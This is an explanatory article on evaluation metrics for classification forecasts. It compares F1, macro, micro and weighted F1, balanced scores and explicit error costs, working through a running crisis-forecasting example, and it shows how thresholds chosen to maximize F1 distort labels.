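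A forecaster who never predicted a crisis would make 50 errors, fewer than Model B. But Model B would still be better if a missed crisis were more than 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

The results for all three categories are:

| Category | Errors, A | Errors, B | F1, A | F1, B | H, A | H, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 115 | 191 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Improvement | 95 | 139 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
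| Crisis | 40 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

On "improvement", Model B has 40 more hits than Model A and 84 more false alarms, or 2.1 extra false alarms per extra hit. Starting from Model A's score, F1 rises if that ratio is below about 2.3, so Model B's F1 is slightly higher. On "stable", Model B has 140 fewer hits and only 64 fewer false alarms, so its F1 is lower.

H is higher for Model B in every category, averaging 0.83 against 0.64 for Model A. Model A correctly identifies 97.5% of the stable cases, but it also calls 95 of the 200 other cases stable, so its specificity for "stable" is only 0.525. This barely lowers F1, because 95 false positives are few compared with 780 true positives, whereas H gives the 200 other cases as much weight as the 800 stable ones.

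### Ferrer's objection to F1

Ferrer has a formula that separates the errors from everything else that affects F1. As a share of all cases, the denominator of F1 is the prevalence plus the share forecast positive, so

1 − F1 = error rate / (prevalence + share forecast positive),

where the error rate is the share of cases that are either misses or false alarms for that category. For crises, this is 0.04/(0.05 + 0.03) for Model A and 0.08/(0.05 + 0.11) for Model B. Both equal 0.50. Model B has twice the error rate, but the denominator is also twice as large because it forecasts crises more often.

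Ferrer's objection follows from F1's denominator. If two systems have the same error rate on the same data, the one that forecasts the positive category more often has the higher F1. Ferrer calls this an "odd thing to reward", since detecting more cases of a category is not good in itself. One of her examples has 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and three systems that each make 90 errors. The system with no misses and 90 false alarms has an F1 of 0.69. With 45 of each, F1 is 0.55, and with 90 misses and no false alarms it is 0.18.

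Ferrer's objection is correct, but its wording could wrongly suggest that F1 rewards false alarms. Adding a false alarm while leaving everything else unchanged always lowers the score. When two systems make the same number of errors on the same cases, the one that forecasts the category more often must have fewer misses and more false alarms. The objection is therefore that F1 treats a miss as worse than a false alarm without letting anyone choose how much worse. This seems a serious fault in a general-purpose measure, though less so where misses are worse by roughly the amount F1 implies.

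In another example on the same data, a system with 10 misses and 90 false alarms makes 100 errors, as many as a system that never forecasts the category. Its F1 is 0.64, compared with zero for never forecasting the category and 0.18 for always forecasting it. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the system is no better than never forecasting the category, but F1 does not show this.

Ferrer also compares systems with the same sum of sensitivity and specificity. Here are three groups from her data with 10% positives, with H calculated from the same error rates:

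| Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | H(Se,Sp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 450 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 810 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 450 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
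| 90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the first two groups, F1 rises steadily as specificity replaces sensitivity. In the last group, where all three systems are poor, F1 is about 0.20 or less and slightly favours sensitivity. The dividing line is 2π, which is 0.20 at a prevalence of 10%. When positives and negatives are equally common, F1 always favours sensitivity. For systems whose rates add up to 1.5, F1 is then 0.80 with perfect sensitivity, 0.75 at balance and 0.67 with perfect specificity.

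F1 favours sensitivity among systems with equal numbers of errors, but specificity among systems with equal sums of the two rates, because these comparisons weight errors differently. Counting errors gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. Adding the two rates gives a miss nine times the weight of a false alarm in these data, because there are nine negatives for each positive. For all but the poorest systems, F1's weighting falls between these two, so relative to misses, it penalises false alarms less than the error count does and more than the sum of the rates does.

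Instead of F1, Ferrer recommends stating the cost of each type of error and calculating the average cost. For good systems, the results agreed more closely with F1 when she gave misses twice the cost of false alarms than when she gave both the same cost. The exchange rate explains why, since at an F1 of 0.67 one miss counts as much as two false alarms. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) and Ferrer's *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025) also recommend costs over F-scores.

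### The case for balance

The best reason to want balance is that it guards against neglect of the rare category. *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes* (2020) describes a class in which 12% of students get a D or an F. A forecaster who predicts no Ds or Fs is right 88% of the time but identifies none of the students who need help, so sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1. A forecaster who predicts a D or an F for everyone has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and an accuracy of 12%.

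H and the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which the paper uses, are zero for both of these forecasters. F1 is zero for the first but 0.21 for the second. F1 therefore protects against neglecting the positive category but not the negative one. The blog post by minaremeli recommends the geometric mean for unequal categories when both categories matter, and F1 when the positive category matters more.

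Like the Peirce score, H also has the advantage of staying stable when prevalence changes. *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* (2025) gives this stability as the reason space weather researchers often use the Peirce score, which they call the true skill statistic.

But balance is only a rough substitute for a judgement about which errors matter, and H can favour it too much. A forecaster who tosses a coin for each case and predicts a crisis on heads has an average sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, so H is 0.50. A model that correctly identifies 15 of the 50 crises and raises no false alarms has an H of only 0.46. H therefore ranks the coin above the model, even though the coin produces about 475 false alarms. The Peirce score, which also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, is zero for the coin and 0.30 for the model, so the problem is H's penalty for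 imbalance, not the equal weighting. Standard F1 also ranks the model higher, with 0.46 against 0.09 for the coin. Model A's H of 0.57 for crises is misleading for the same reason. It looks barely better than a coin toss, although two-thirds of the model's crisis forecasts were right.

Some applications need an unbalanced forecast. *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes* notes that if helping a student costs little and carries no risk, it may be right to aim for high sensitivity and accept the false alarms. *Spatio-temporal machine learning for multi-horizon prediction of bluetongue outbreaks*, which forecasts a livestock disease, uses F2, the F-score with β set to 2, because a missed outbreak month is usually more serious than a manageable false alarm.

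Under F2, one more hit offsets (5 − F)/F false alarms, where F is now the F2 score. At a score of 0.5, that is nine false alarms, compared with three under F1. F2 breaks the tie between the two models on crises, with scores of 0.43 for Model A and 0.65 for Model B.

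## What happens when the categories' F1-scores are averaged?

Averaging the categories' F1-scores gives one number for the whole set of forecasts, but that number depends on how much weight each category gets. Macro F1 is the plain average, so with three categories each counts for a third. Weighted F1 weights each category by the number of cases in it. Micro F1 is a single F1 calculated from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all categories. Some authors also use "macro F1" for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of the categories' average precision and average recall.

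The table shows the results for the running example, with macro recall (the unweighted average of the categories' sensitivities) for comparison. The last column is for a forecaster who always predicts "stable", with precision set to zero for the categories they never predict.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Always "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.862 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
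| Macro F1 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 0.296 |
| F1 of average precision and recall | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.296 |
| Macro recall | 0.625 | 0.789 | 0.333 |

Model A leads on every version of F1, but its lead ranges from 0.080 to 0.004. Model B leads on macro recall by 0.164.

### Why micro F1 equals accuracy

Every wrong forecast is a false negative for the true category and a false positive for the predicted category. The pooled false negatives and the pooled false positives therefore each equal the number of errors. Model A has 875 correct forecasts and 125 errors, so its micro F1 is 1,750 / (1,750 + 125 + 125), or 0.875, which is also its accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives the general result that micro F1 equals accuracy whenever each case has exactly one true category and one forecast.

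Micro F1 is a weighted average of the categories' F1-scores, where each category's weight is the number of cases in it plus the number of times the model forecast it. For Model A the weights are 1,675, 245 and 80. Weighted F1 differs because its weights are the numbers of cases alone. Model B forecasts "stable" only 671 times, so "stable" has 74% of the weight in its micro F1 but 80% in its weighted F1. As "stable" is also Model B's best category, its weighted F1 is higher than its micro F1, which equals its accuracy.

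Weighted F1 also does not always lie between precision and recall, according to the documentation of *f1_score*, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. With the same weighting, Model A's precision is 0.865 and its recall is 0.875, but its weighted F1 is 0.862.

### Which categories and cases are included

Micro F1 no longer equals accuracy if a category is left out. The scikit-learn library allows this so that users can exclude a "negative class" such as "stable". Without "stable", Model B now leads slightly on both averages, with a micro F1 of 0.586 against Model A's 0.585 and a macro F1 of 0.562 against 0.556.

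Leaving out the stable *cases* as well makes a much bigger difference. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026), a study of silicon wafers, reports a macro F1 over eight types of defect, calculated only on wafers that have a defect. It warns that this is not the average of the eight F1-scores from the full data. If we do the same with the 200 cases that were not stable, macro F1 is 0.59 for Model A and 0.83 for Model B. This excludes 160 of Model B's 174 false alarms for "improvement" and "crisis", because they came from stable cases.

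Another problem is that a test set may contain no cases of a rare category. By default, scikit-learn averages F1 over every category that appears in the true outcomes or the forecasts. Suppose no crises occur in the test period and a model has an F1 of about 0.90 on each of the other two categories. If it never forecasts a crisis, its macro F1 is 0.90. If it forecasts one crisis, "crisis" enters the average with an F1 of zero, and macro F1 falls to about 0.60. The wafer study avoids this drop by fixing the list of categories in advance and giving an absent category an F1 of zero, but even a perfect forecaster could then score at most 0.67 in a period without crises.

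### How much does one case count?

Macro F1 gives categories equal weight, so it cannot also give cases equal weight. To see how much one case matters, let F be a category's F1 and let Z be the number of cases in the category plus the number of forecasts of it. Correcting a wrong forecast has two effects:

- The true category gains a hit, which raises its F1 by (2 − F)/(Z + 1).
- The category that the model had wrongly named loses a false alarm, which raises its F1 by F/(Z − 1).

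Macro F1 rises by a third of the total. Both effects are larger when Z is small, so corrections that involve a small category count for more. This table shows how much each score would rise, in thousandths, if Model A corrected one error:

| Error corrected | Micro F1 | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable called improvement | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| Stable called crisis | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.32 | 0.42 |
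| Improvement called stable | 1.00 | 1.29 | 2.07 | 2.22 |
| Improvement called crisis | 1.00 | 1.16 | 3.99 | 2.22 |
| Crisis called stable | 1.00 | 1.37 | 6.36 | 6.67 |
| Crisis called improvement | 1.00 | 1.30 | 7.01 | 6.67 |

Correcting the forecast for a crisis that Model A misclassified as stable raises macro F1 about six times as much as correcting the forecast for a stable case that it misclassified as improvement. For macro recall, the ratio is 16, because there are 16 times as many stable cases as crises.

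Unlike macro recall, macro F1 depends on which wrong category the model forecasts. Wrongly calling a stable case a crisis lowers macro F1 more than twice as much as wrongly calling it an improvement, because a false alarm reduces precision more in a category that the model seldom forecasts. This is why the two scores rank the models differently. Model B identifies many more of the improvements and crises, which greatly increases its macro recall, but its many false alarms in those small categories lower its macro F1.

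As with F1 on a single category, the weight of an error in macro F1 depends on the model that makes it. The comparison that gave a ratio of six for Model A gives a ratio of four for Model B. Correcting a crisis that Model B forecast as stable adds 3.3 thousandths to its macro F1, about half as much as for Model A, because Model B forecasts crises more often and so has a larger Z.

### Two formulas with the name "macro F1"

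Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. One is the average of the categories' F1-scores, which is what scikit-learn calculates and what "macro F1" means here. The other, which Opitz and Burst call the "F1 of averages", is the harmonic mean of the categories' average precision and average recall.

The F1 of averages is never lower than macro F1. The two are equal when precision equals recall in every category, and they diverge when some categories have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. The difference can approach 0.5 if the number of categories is even. For an odd number n, the limit is 0.5 − 1/(2n²), which is 0.44 for three categories.

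Their most extreme example has two categories and 10,200 cases, of which a classifier gets only 200 right. All 10,000 errors are cases of category b that it called a:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category a | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Category b | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.02 |

Macro F1 is 0.02, which seems fair for a classifier that is wrong 98% of the time. The F1 of averages is 0.505, because perfect recall on one category and perfect precision on the other offset very low precision on the first and very low recall on the second. Both formulas would give 0.02 if the same number of errors were split evenly between the categories, so the F1 of averages is higher here only because the errors are skewed.

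The choice between the two averages can change which classifier looks better. In another of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one category raised its F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered its macro F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They also scored random guesses on 1,000 simulated datasets in which one category had 95% of the cases. The highest F1 of averages was about 0.56, and the highest macro F1 was about 0.41. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.72.

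The F1 of averages is only slightly higher than the macro F1 for both models, by 0.014 for Model A and 0.026 for Model B. The difference is larger for Model B, whose errors are more skewed. Its precision is well above its sensitivity for "stable" (0.95 against 0.80) and well below it for "crisis" (0.36 against 0.80). Using the F1 of averages instead of the macro F1 therefore removes most of Model A's lead.

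It is often hard to tell which formula a publication used. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* uses the name "Macro F1-Score" for the F1 of averages. *L-VITeX* (2024), a paper on image recognition for exploring terrain, describes the F1 of averages in words but prints the formula for macro F1. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from shared tasks (competitions in language processing) and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. One team reported developing its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 from average precision and recall.

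Opitz and Burst recommend using macro F1, or at least saying which formula was used. Their recommendation seems right for anyone who wants to know whether each category was forecast well, because a category with very low precision or recall cannot have a high F1.

### Opitz's five properties

Researchers often choose a macro score because their categories are unequal in size, without saying what they expect it to do about this. Opitz sets out five properties that they might want:

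- **Monotonicity:** another correct forecast never lowers the score, and another error never raises it.
- **Class sensitivity:** the score can depend on which categories the correct forecasts and errors involve, not just on how many there are.
- **Class decomposability:** the score is an unweighted mean of separate scores for the categories.
- **Prevalence invariance:** the score does not depend on how common each category is.
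- **Chance correction:** the best score available to someone guessing at random depends only on the number of categories.

| Score | Monotonicity | Class sensitivity | Decomposability | Prevalence invariance | Chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Macro F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| F1 of averages | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
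| Macro recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Macro F1 is easier to interpret than the F1 of a single category because its benchmark for random guessing depends only on the number of categories. Someone who guesses at random does best by naming each category as often as it occurs, which gives an expected macro F1 of 1/n for n categories. With three categories this is 0.33, however unequal they are. Accuracy has no such fixed benchmark. In the running example, always saying "stable" gives an accuracy of 0.80, which is higher than Model B's.

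Macro F1 gives the categories equal weight, but it is not prevalence invariant, because each category's F1 still depends on how common that category and the others are. Suppose that there were 100 crises instead of 50, and that each model misclassified them in the same proportions as before. Model A's macro F1 would barely change, from 0.681 to 0.684. Model B's would rise from 0.664 to 0.708, because its correct crisis alarms would double while the number of false ones stayed the same. Model B would then be ahead, although macro recall would stay at 0.625 for Model A and 0.789 for Model B because their error rates would not have changed. The claim that macro F1 "treats all classes equally" may therefore be an overstatement.

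Weighted F1 lacks four of the five properties, and its failure of monotonicity is the strangest. Opitz proves it with a derivative, but a small example shows how it happens. Take 30 cases, ten in each of three categories X, Y and Z. A model gets every X right, calls every Y a Z and calls every Z a Y. The F1 is 1 for X and zero for the others, so weighted F1 is 10/30, or 0.333. Now add one more X, which the model wrongly calls Y:

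| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for X | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| Weight of X | 10/30 | 11/31 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.333 | 0.338 |
| Accuracy | 0.333 | 0.323 |
| Macro F1 | 0.333 | 0.317 |

The model's weighted F1 has gone up even though it has made another error. The new case slightly lowers the F1 for X but increases the weight of X, the only category where the model does well.

Opitz's derivative implies that adding an error can raise weighted F1 only when weighted F1 is below 0.5, so Models A and B are not affected. This also can't happen between two models that face the same cases, because the weights are then fixed, and turning a correct forecast into an error always lowers the score. It matters mainly when someone compares poor results from different samples. Opitz's more general objection is harder to answer. Weighted F1 depends on prevalence about as much as accuracy does and is harder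 to interpret, and Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer it.

### Do rare categories get too much weight?

Lipton and colleagues argue that macro F1 gives rare categories more than equal weight because skill can raise their F1 further. The no-skill benchmark, the F1 for always naming a category, is already high for a common category but close to zero for a rare one. Even perfect forecasts can therefore add little to a common category's F1, while they can raise a rare category's F1 by nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

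Their example has two labels that can apply to the same item, one with a prevalence of 50% and the other with 10%. A forecaster with no skill gets an F1 of 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, for a macro F1 of 0.42. Forecasting the rare label perfectly would raise the macro F1 to about 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the common label. The potential gain is about two and a half times as large for the rare label, although both labels count equally in the average.

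The same calculation for the running example gives these results:

| Category | No-skill F1 | Most that skill can add to macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Improvement | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Crisis | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Skill at forecasting crises can therefore add about eight times as much to macro F1 as skill at forecasting stable cases. The comparison is rough, because a forecaster who names one category per case cannot reach all three benchmarks at once. It also doesn't measure how hard the gains are to achieve. High F1-scores are difficult to reach in small categories, so a forecaster might still find it easier to raise the F1-score for "stable".

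Micro F1 has the opposite fault. Lipton and colleagues show that when one label is much rarer than the others, micro F1 is almost the same whether a model forecasts that label perfectly or fails completely.

### Equal weights or explicit costs?

The usual defence of macro F1 is that it stops a forecaster from neglecting rare outcomes. Suppose that Model A instead forecast "stable" for the 20 crises that it had identified correctly. Its accuracy would fall only from 0.875 to 0.855, but its macro F1 would fall from 0.681 to 0.511. Someone who looked only at accuracy might not notice that the model had stopped identifying crises.

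*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) makes this case with data on types of forest cover. Micro F1 averaged 0.89 and macro F1 averaged 0.84, which showed that the models did worse on the rarer types. On a dataset of dry beans, macro F1 was slightly higher than micro F1, so the models did not do worse on the smaller categories. The guide recommends macro F1 for more equal performance across categories and micro F1 for getting as many cases right as possible. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) also says that macro F1 makes weakness in a small category easier to see. In its example, micro F1 is 80.0% and macro F1 is 75.7%, because the model identifies only half the cases in one category. It adds that the results for each category are still needed to locate the errors.

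Imbalance between categories does not by itself justify a particular average, because it does not establish which errors matter more. Papers cite it in support of opposite choices. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of language models, prefers macro F1 to micro F1 because its categories are "slightly imbalanced", with 58 cases of one and 43 of another. *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026) uses weighted F1 as its main score because it "accounts for class imbalance". Macro F1 counts a rare category as much as a common one, while weighted F1 lets large categories dominate.

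*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* rejects both micro and macro F1 for this kind of problem. The forecaster makes one decision per case, but these scores treat it as several separate yes-or-no questions. Different ways of combining the answers can lead to different conclusions, and none directly reflects what the user needs. The paper instead recommends a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to each pairing of a true category with a forecast. Ferrer points out that the average of these costs, called the expected cost, works for any number of categories without one-versus-rest calculations.

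A simple cost matrix shows the difference between Models A and B. It gives a missed crisis a weight of c and every other error a weight of 1. Model A misses 30 crises and makes 95 other errors, for a total of 30c + 95. Model B misses 10 crises and makes 195 other errors, for a total of 10c + 195. The totals are equal when c is 5, so Model B is better if a missed crisis is more than five times as bad as another error, and Model A is better if it is less than five times as bad. People who know what a missed crisis would lead to can debate whether five is too high or too low much more easily than whether a macro F1 of 0.681 is better than one of 0.664.

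Explicit weights for each kind of error seem easier to justify than macro F1 whenever the forecasts serve a known purpose. Macro F1 reflects a reasonable wish not to neglect crises, but it does so through weights that nobody chose and that change with the model and the mix of cases. The argument for macro F1 is stronger when a benchmark serves many users who would weight errors differently, or when nobody knows how common each outcome will be. Opitz is more permissive than Ferrer and advises evaluators to argue for their chosen metric and consider reporting more than one. This advice rests partly on a reanalysis of a shared task, which found that the ranking of systems depended on the metric. With only three categories, evaluators can also easily publish the full confusion matrix, from which each user can calculate a total using their own weights.

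## What should a forecaster say to get the highest F1?

To get the highest F1 for a category, a forecaster should forecast it whenever its probability is at least half of the best F1 they can achieve. This assumes that their probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, a crisis follows in 20% of the cases where they put its probability at 20%. This threshold is never more than 0.5, and it is much lower for outcomes that are hard to predict. A forecaster who wants a high F1 will therefore often forecast a crisis while believing that one is unlikely.

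### From probabilities to labels

Naming the most probable category gives the highest expected accuracy if the probabilities are calibrated. The best fixed threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed crisis is c times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is 1/(1 + c), or 20% when c is 4.

People aiming for a particular score usually tune the threshold instead. They try many values on cases with known outcomes and keep the one that scores best. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino, 2025) describes this as common practice for yes-or-no problems.

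The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose that a calibrated model forecasts 1,000 cases, of which 50 turn out to be crises. It gives 200 cases a 20% risk of crisis, and 40 of them become crises. It gives the other 800 a risk of 1.25%, and 10 of them become crises. A crisis is never the most probable outcome, so a forecaster who names the most probable outcome never forecasts one and gets a crisis F1 of zero. Here are the expected results of forecasting more crises, starting with the riskier cases:

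| Cases called crises | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.00 |
| 100 of the 200 at 20% | 20 | 80 | 30 | 0.27 |
| All 200 at 20% | 40 | 160 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Those 200 and half of the rest | 45 | 555 | 5 | 0.14 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 0.10 |

The best policy is to call all 200 riskier cases crises and none of the others. Half of the resulting F1 is 16%, which lies between the two risks of 20% and 1.25%, as the rule requires.

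### Why the threshold is half of the best F1

F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the number of forecasts of the category plus the number of cases in it. Suppose that a forecaster with an F1 of F calls one more case a crisis, and that its risk is p. The expected number of hits rises by p, so the numerator rises by 2p. The denominator rises by 1, whether or not the forecast is right. Adding 2p to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises it only if 2p is more than the fraction itself, so F1 rises if

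p > F/2.

When F1 is at its highest possible value, F, the forecaster calls a crisis in every case with a risk above F/2 and in no case with a risk below it. Otherwise, changing a call would raise F1. This threshold is equivalent to the exchange rate (2 − F)/F, the number of false alarms that one more hit offsets. At an F1 of 0.32, one more hit offsets 5.25 false alarms. Cases with a 20% risk bring only four false alarms per hit on average, so calling them crises raises F1.

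Lipton and colleagues prove the rule and extend it to models whose scores are not probabilities. With such a model, the forecaster should name the category if the ratio of positives to negatives among cases with the same score is at least TP/(TP + FP + FN), calculated for the set of labels that gives the highest F1. In the example, this threshold is 40/210, or 0.19, and the ratio among the riskier cases is higher, at 0.25.

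A more complicated labelling rule would not do better in a large sample. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) proves that no classifier has a higher F1 than the best threshold on the true probabilities. A proof in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) shows why. For any given sensitivity, labelling the cases with the strongest evidence as positive produces the fewest false alarms, and fewer false alarms mean a higher F1. A model's probabilities can therefore be wrong, as long as it ranks cases correctly and the forecaster can find the right cut-off.

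### The threshold depends on the other cases

The label that maximizes F1 for one case depends on how predictable the other cases are, whereas a forecaster who faces fixed penalties for errors can decide each case separately. Suppose we add 100 cases with a 90% risk to the example, and 90 of them become crises. If the forecaster calls only these 100 cases crises, F1 is 180/240, or 0.75. If they also call the 200 cases with a 20% risk crises, F1 falls to 260/440, or 0.59. The threshold for calling a case a crisis is now 0.375, so the forecaster should withdraw all 200 earlier warnings, even though the risk in those cases is still 20%.

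Lipton and colleagues consider a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If it is the most likely positive in its batch, the forecaster should call it positive. If it belongs to a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the forecaster should call it negative. Christen and colleagues trace the problem to a 1995 paper by Lewis, which showed that no fixed threshold is sure to maximize the F-measure when the distribution of scores is unknown. This is a problem for forecasters who must publish each forecast before they know the rest of the year's cases.

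Ye and colleagues measured how much using a fixed threshold can lower F1 when the mix of cases changes. They chose a threshold on simulated data in which half the cases were positive, then applied it to 5,000 new cases that each had less than a 50% chance of being positive. Even with the true probabilities, the threshold gave an F1 of only 0.21, while choosing labels to maximize the new batch's expected F1 gave 0.38. With probabilities a model learned from the data, the scores were 0.11 and 0.36.

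The rule also explains why a forecaster with no skill does best by always naming the category. Such a forecaster gives every case a risk of π, which is always above the threshold of half the no-skill F1, or π/(1 + π). At 5% prevalence, this threshold is 0.048, and it would be higher for a forecaster with more skill.

Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they assigned biomedical articles subject terms from a list of 26,853. Their data compression could discard very rare words, so the model may have had almost no information about some rare terms. When they chose thresholds to maximize macro F1, the model assigned several of these terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The best F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002, while the threshold for "Humans", which the model predicted well, was 0.458. Macro F1 averaged over so many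 terms that the absurd labels were easy to miss. Thresholds chosen for micro F1 did not produce such labels.

### What the labels tell a reader

In the example, each of the 200 crisis warnings has an 80% chance of being wrong. A reader who takes "crisis" to mean "a crisis is likely" will be badly misled, because it means "the risk is above 16%". The warnings might still be useful, but a high F1 doesn't show that they are. If a missed crisis is three times as bad as a false alarm, a forecaster who maximizes F1 still issues the warnings, even though the total loss is 160 + 3 × 10 = 190 with them and 3 × 50 = 150 without them.

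The labels also don't show differences in risk. Suppose a better-informed forecaster discovers that 10 of the 200 cases have a 90% risk and the other 190 have a risk of about 16.3%. Both risks are above the threshold of 0.16, so the best labels are still the same 200 warnings and F1 is still 0.32. The forecaster now knows where nine of the crises will probably happen, but neither the labels nor the score reflects this. Finding a larger group of high-risk cases would have raised the best F1, so some kinds of extra knowledge do improve the score.

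Counting the labels is misleading too, since there are 200 warnings for 50 crises. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) found a milder version of this in real data. They used a model to detect 19 values, such as security and achievement, in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The model found 28% more mentions than the expert annotators had when its threshold was tuned for macro F1, and 39% fewer at the default threshold of 0.5.

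Yeste and Rosso also used separate validation data to choose a threshold for each value at which the model named it as often as the annotators did. The model's total was then within 1% of the annotators' count, and macro F1 was no lower than with the tuned threshold. In other cases, avoiding over-counting can lower F1. In the crisis example, a forecaster who issued 50 warnings, picked from the 200 riskier cases, would expect 10 hits and an F1 of 0.20 instead of 0.32.

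### When two categories pass their thresholds

With three categories, each has its own threshold, and one case can pass more than one. The threshold for "stable" cannot exceed 0.5, so a case with a 60% chance of being stable and a 20% chance of crisis passes it and, in the example above, also passes the threshold for "crisis". If the model predicts all three categories well, a case with chances of 40%, 35% and 25% might pass none.

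This conflict doesn't arise when a case can have several labels at once. Mohri and Zhong (2026) point out in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* that maximizing macro F1 then means maximizing each label's F1 separately, if the model can score each label independently. A forecaster who must name exactly one outcome can't maximize each F1 separately, because naming "crisis" means not naming "stable".

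Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, prove that the best single-label rule for a broad group of scores is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost, under some table of costs. The group includes macro F1, with a mild condition on the data. The costs depend on both the score and the data. For macro F1 we can find them by extending the earlier derivation. Let Z again be the number of cases in a category plus the number of forecasts of it. Naming the category for a case with probability p changes its F1 by about

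(2p − F)/Z,

and the forecaster should choose the category where this is largest.

Starting from Model A's results, a forecaster might face a case that is 60% likely to be stable, 10% likely to be an improvement and 30% likely to be a crisis. Calling it stable adds about 0.00016 to the F1 for "stable". Calling it a crisis adds about 0.00125 to the F1 for "crisis", because Z is only 80 for crises and 1,675 for stable cases. "Crisis" is therefore the better call for macro F1, although the case is twice as likely to be stable. If the chance of stability stays at 60%, "crisis" is the better call whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 26%.

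Finding the best rule is harder than tuning one threshold. Narasimhan and colleagues note that a search with n categories may involve as many as n² costs (nine for three categories), and that the time for a brute-force search grows exponentially with the number of costs. Their algorithms avoid this search by solving a series of ordinary problems with fixed costs.

Marchetti and colleagues propose a simpler rule with one threshold per category. The thresholds sum to one, and the forecaster names the category whose probability exceeds its threshold by the most. Each case gets exactly one label unless there is a tie. If the thresholds are equal, the forecaster names the most probable category. They report that tuning the thresholds after training consistently improved performance across several image datasets, including one of sunspots in three unequal categories.

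Tuning thresholds one category at a time has worked less well elsewhere. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) fitted a separate one-versus-rest threshold for each category and resolved conflicts by dividing each probability by its threshold and choosing the largest result. This lowered accuracy for six of the seven systems tested, by up to 0.94 percentage points. Some thresholds were as extreme as 0.006 or 0.99, because the models separated the validation cases almost perfectly and a wide range of thresholds fitted the data about equally well. The drop in accuracy does not rule out a gain in F1, but thresholds that unstable are a poor basis for forecasts of new cases.

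### A forecast that cannot be exactly right

F1 can even favour a forecast that has no chance of being entirely correct. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, gives an example with five possible labels, where each case can have several. The score is "instance F1", which compares the predicted set of labels with the true set for one case and is then averaged over cases. The true set always contains label 1 and one other label:

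| True set | Probability | F1 for forecasting {1, 2} | F1 for forecasting {1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| {1, 3} | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| {1, 4} | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| {1, 5} | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Expected F1 | | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The true set is never {1}, but forecasting {1} has a higher expected F1 than forecasting {1, 2}, the most likely set. The forecaster hedges by leaving out the uncertain second label, giving up the chance of a perfect score in return for a decent score every time.

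Accuracy would favour {1, 2}, because it rewards naming the most likely set. Resin therefore questions the common practice of evaluating the same predictions with both accuracy and instance F1. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) similarly warns that algorithms trained for one objective usually do worse on another.

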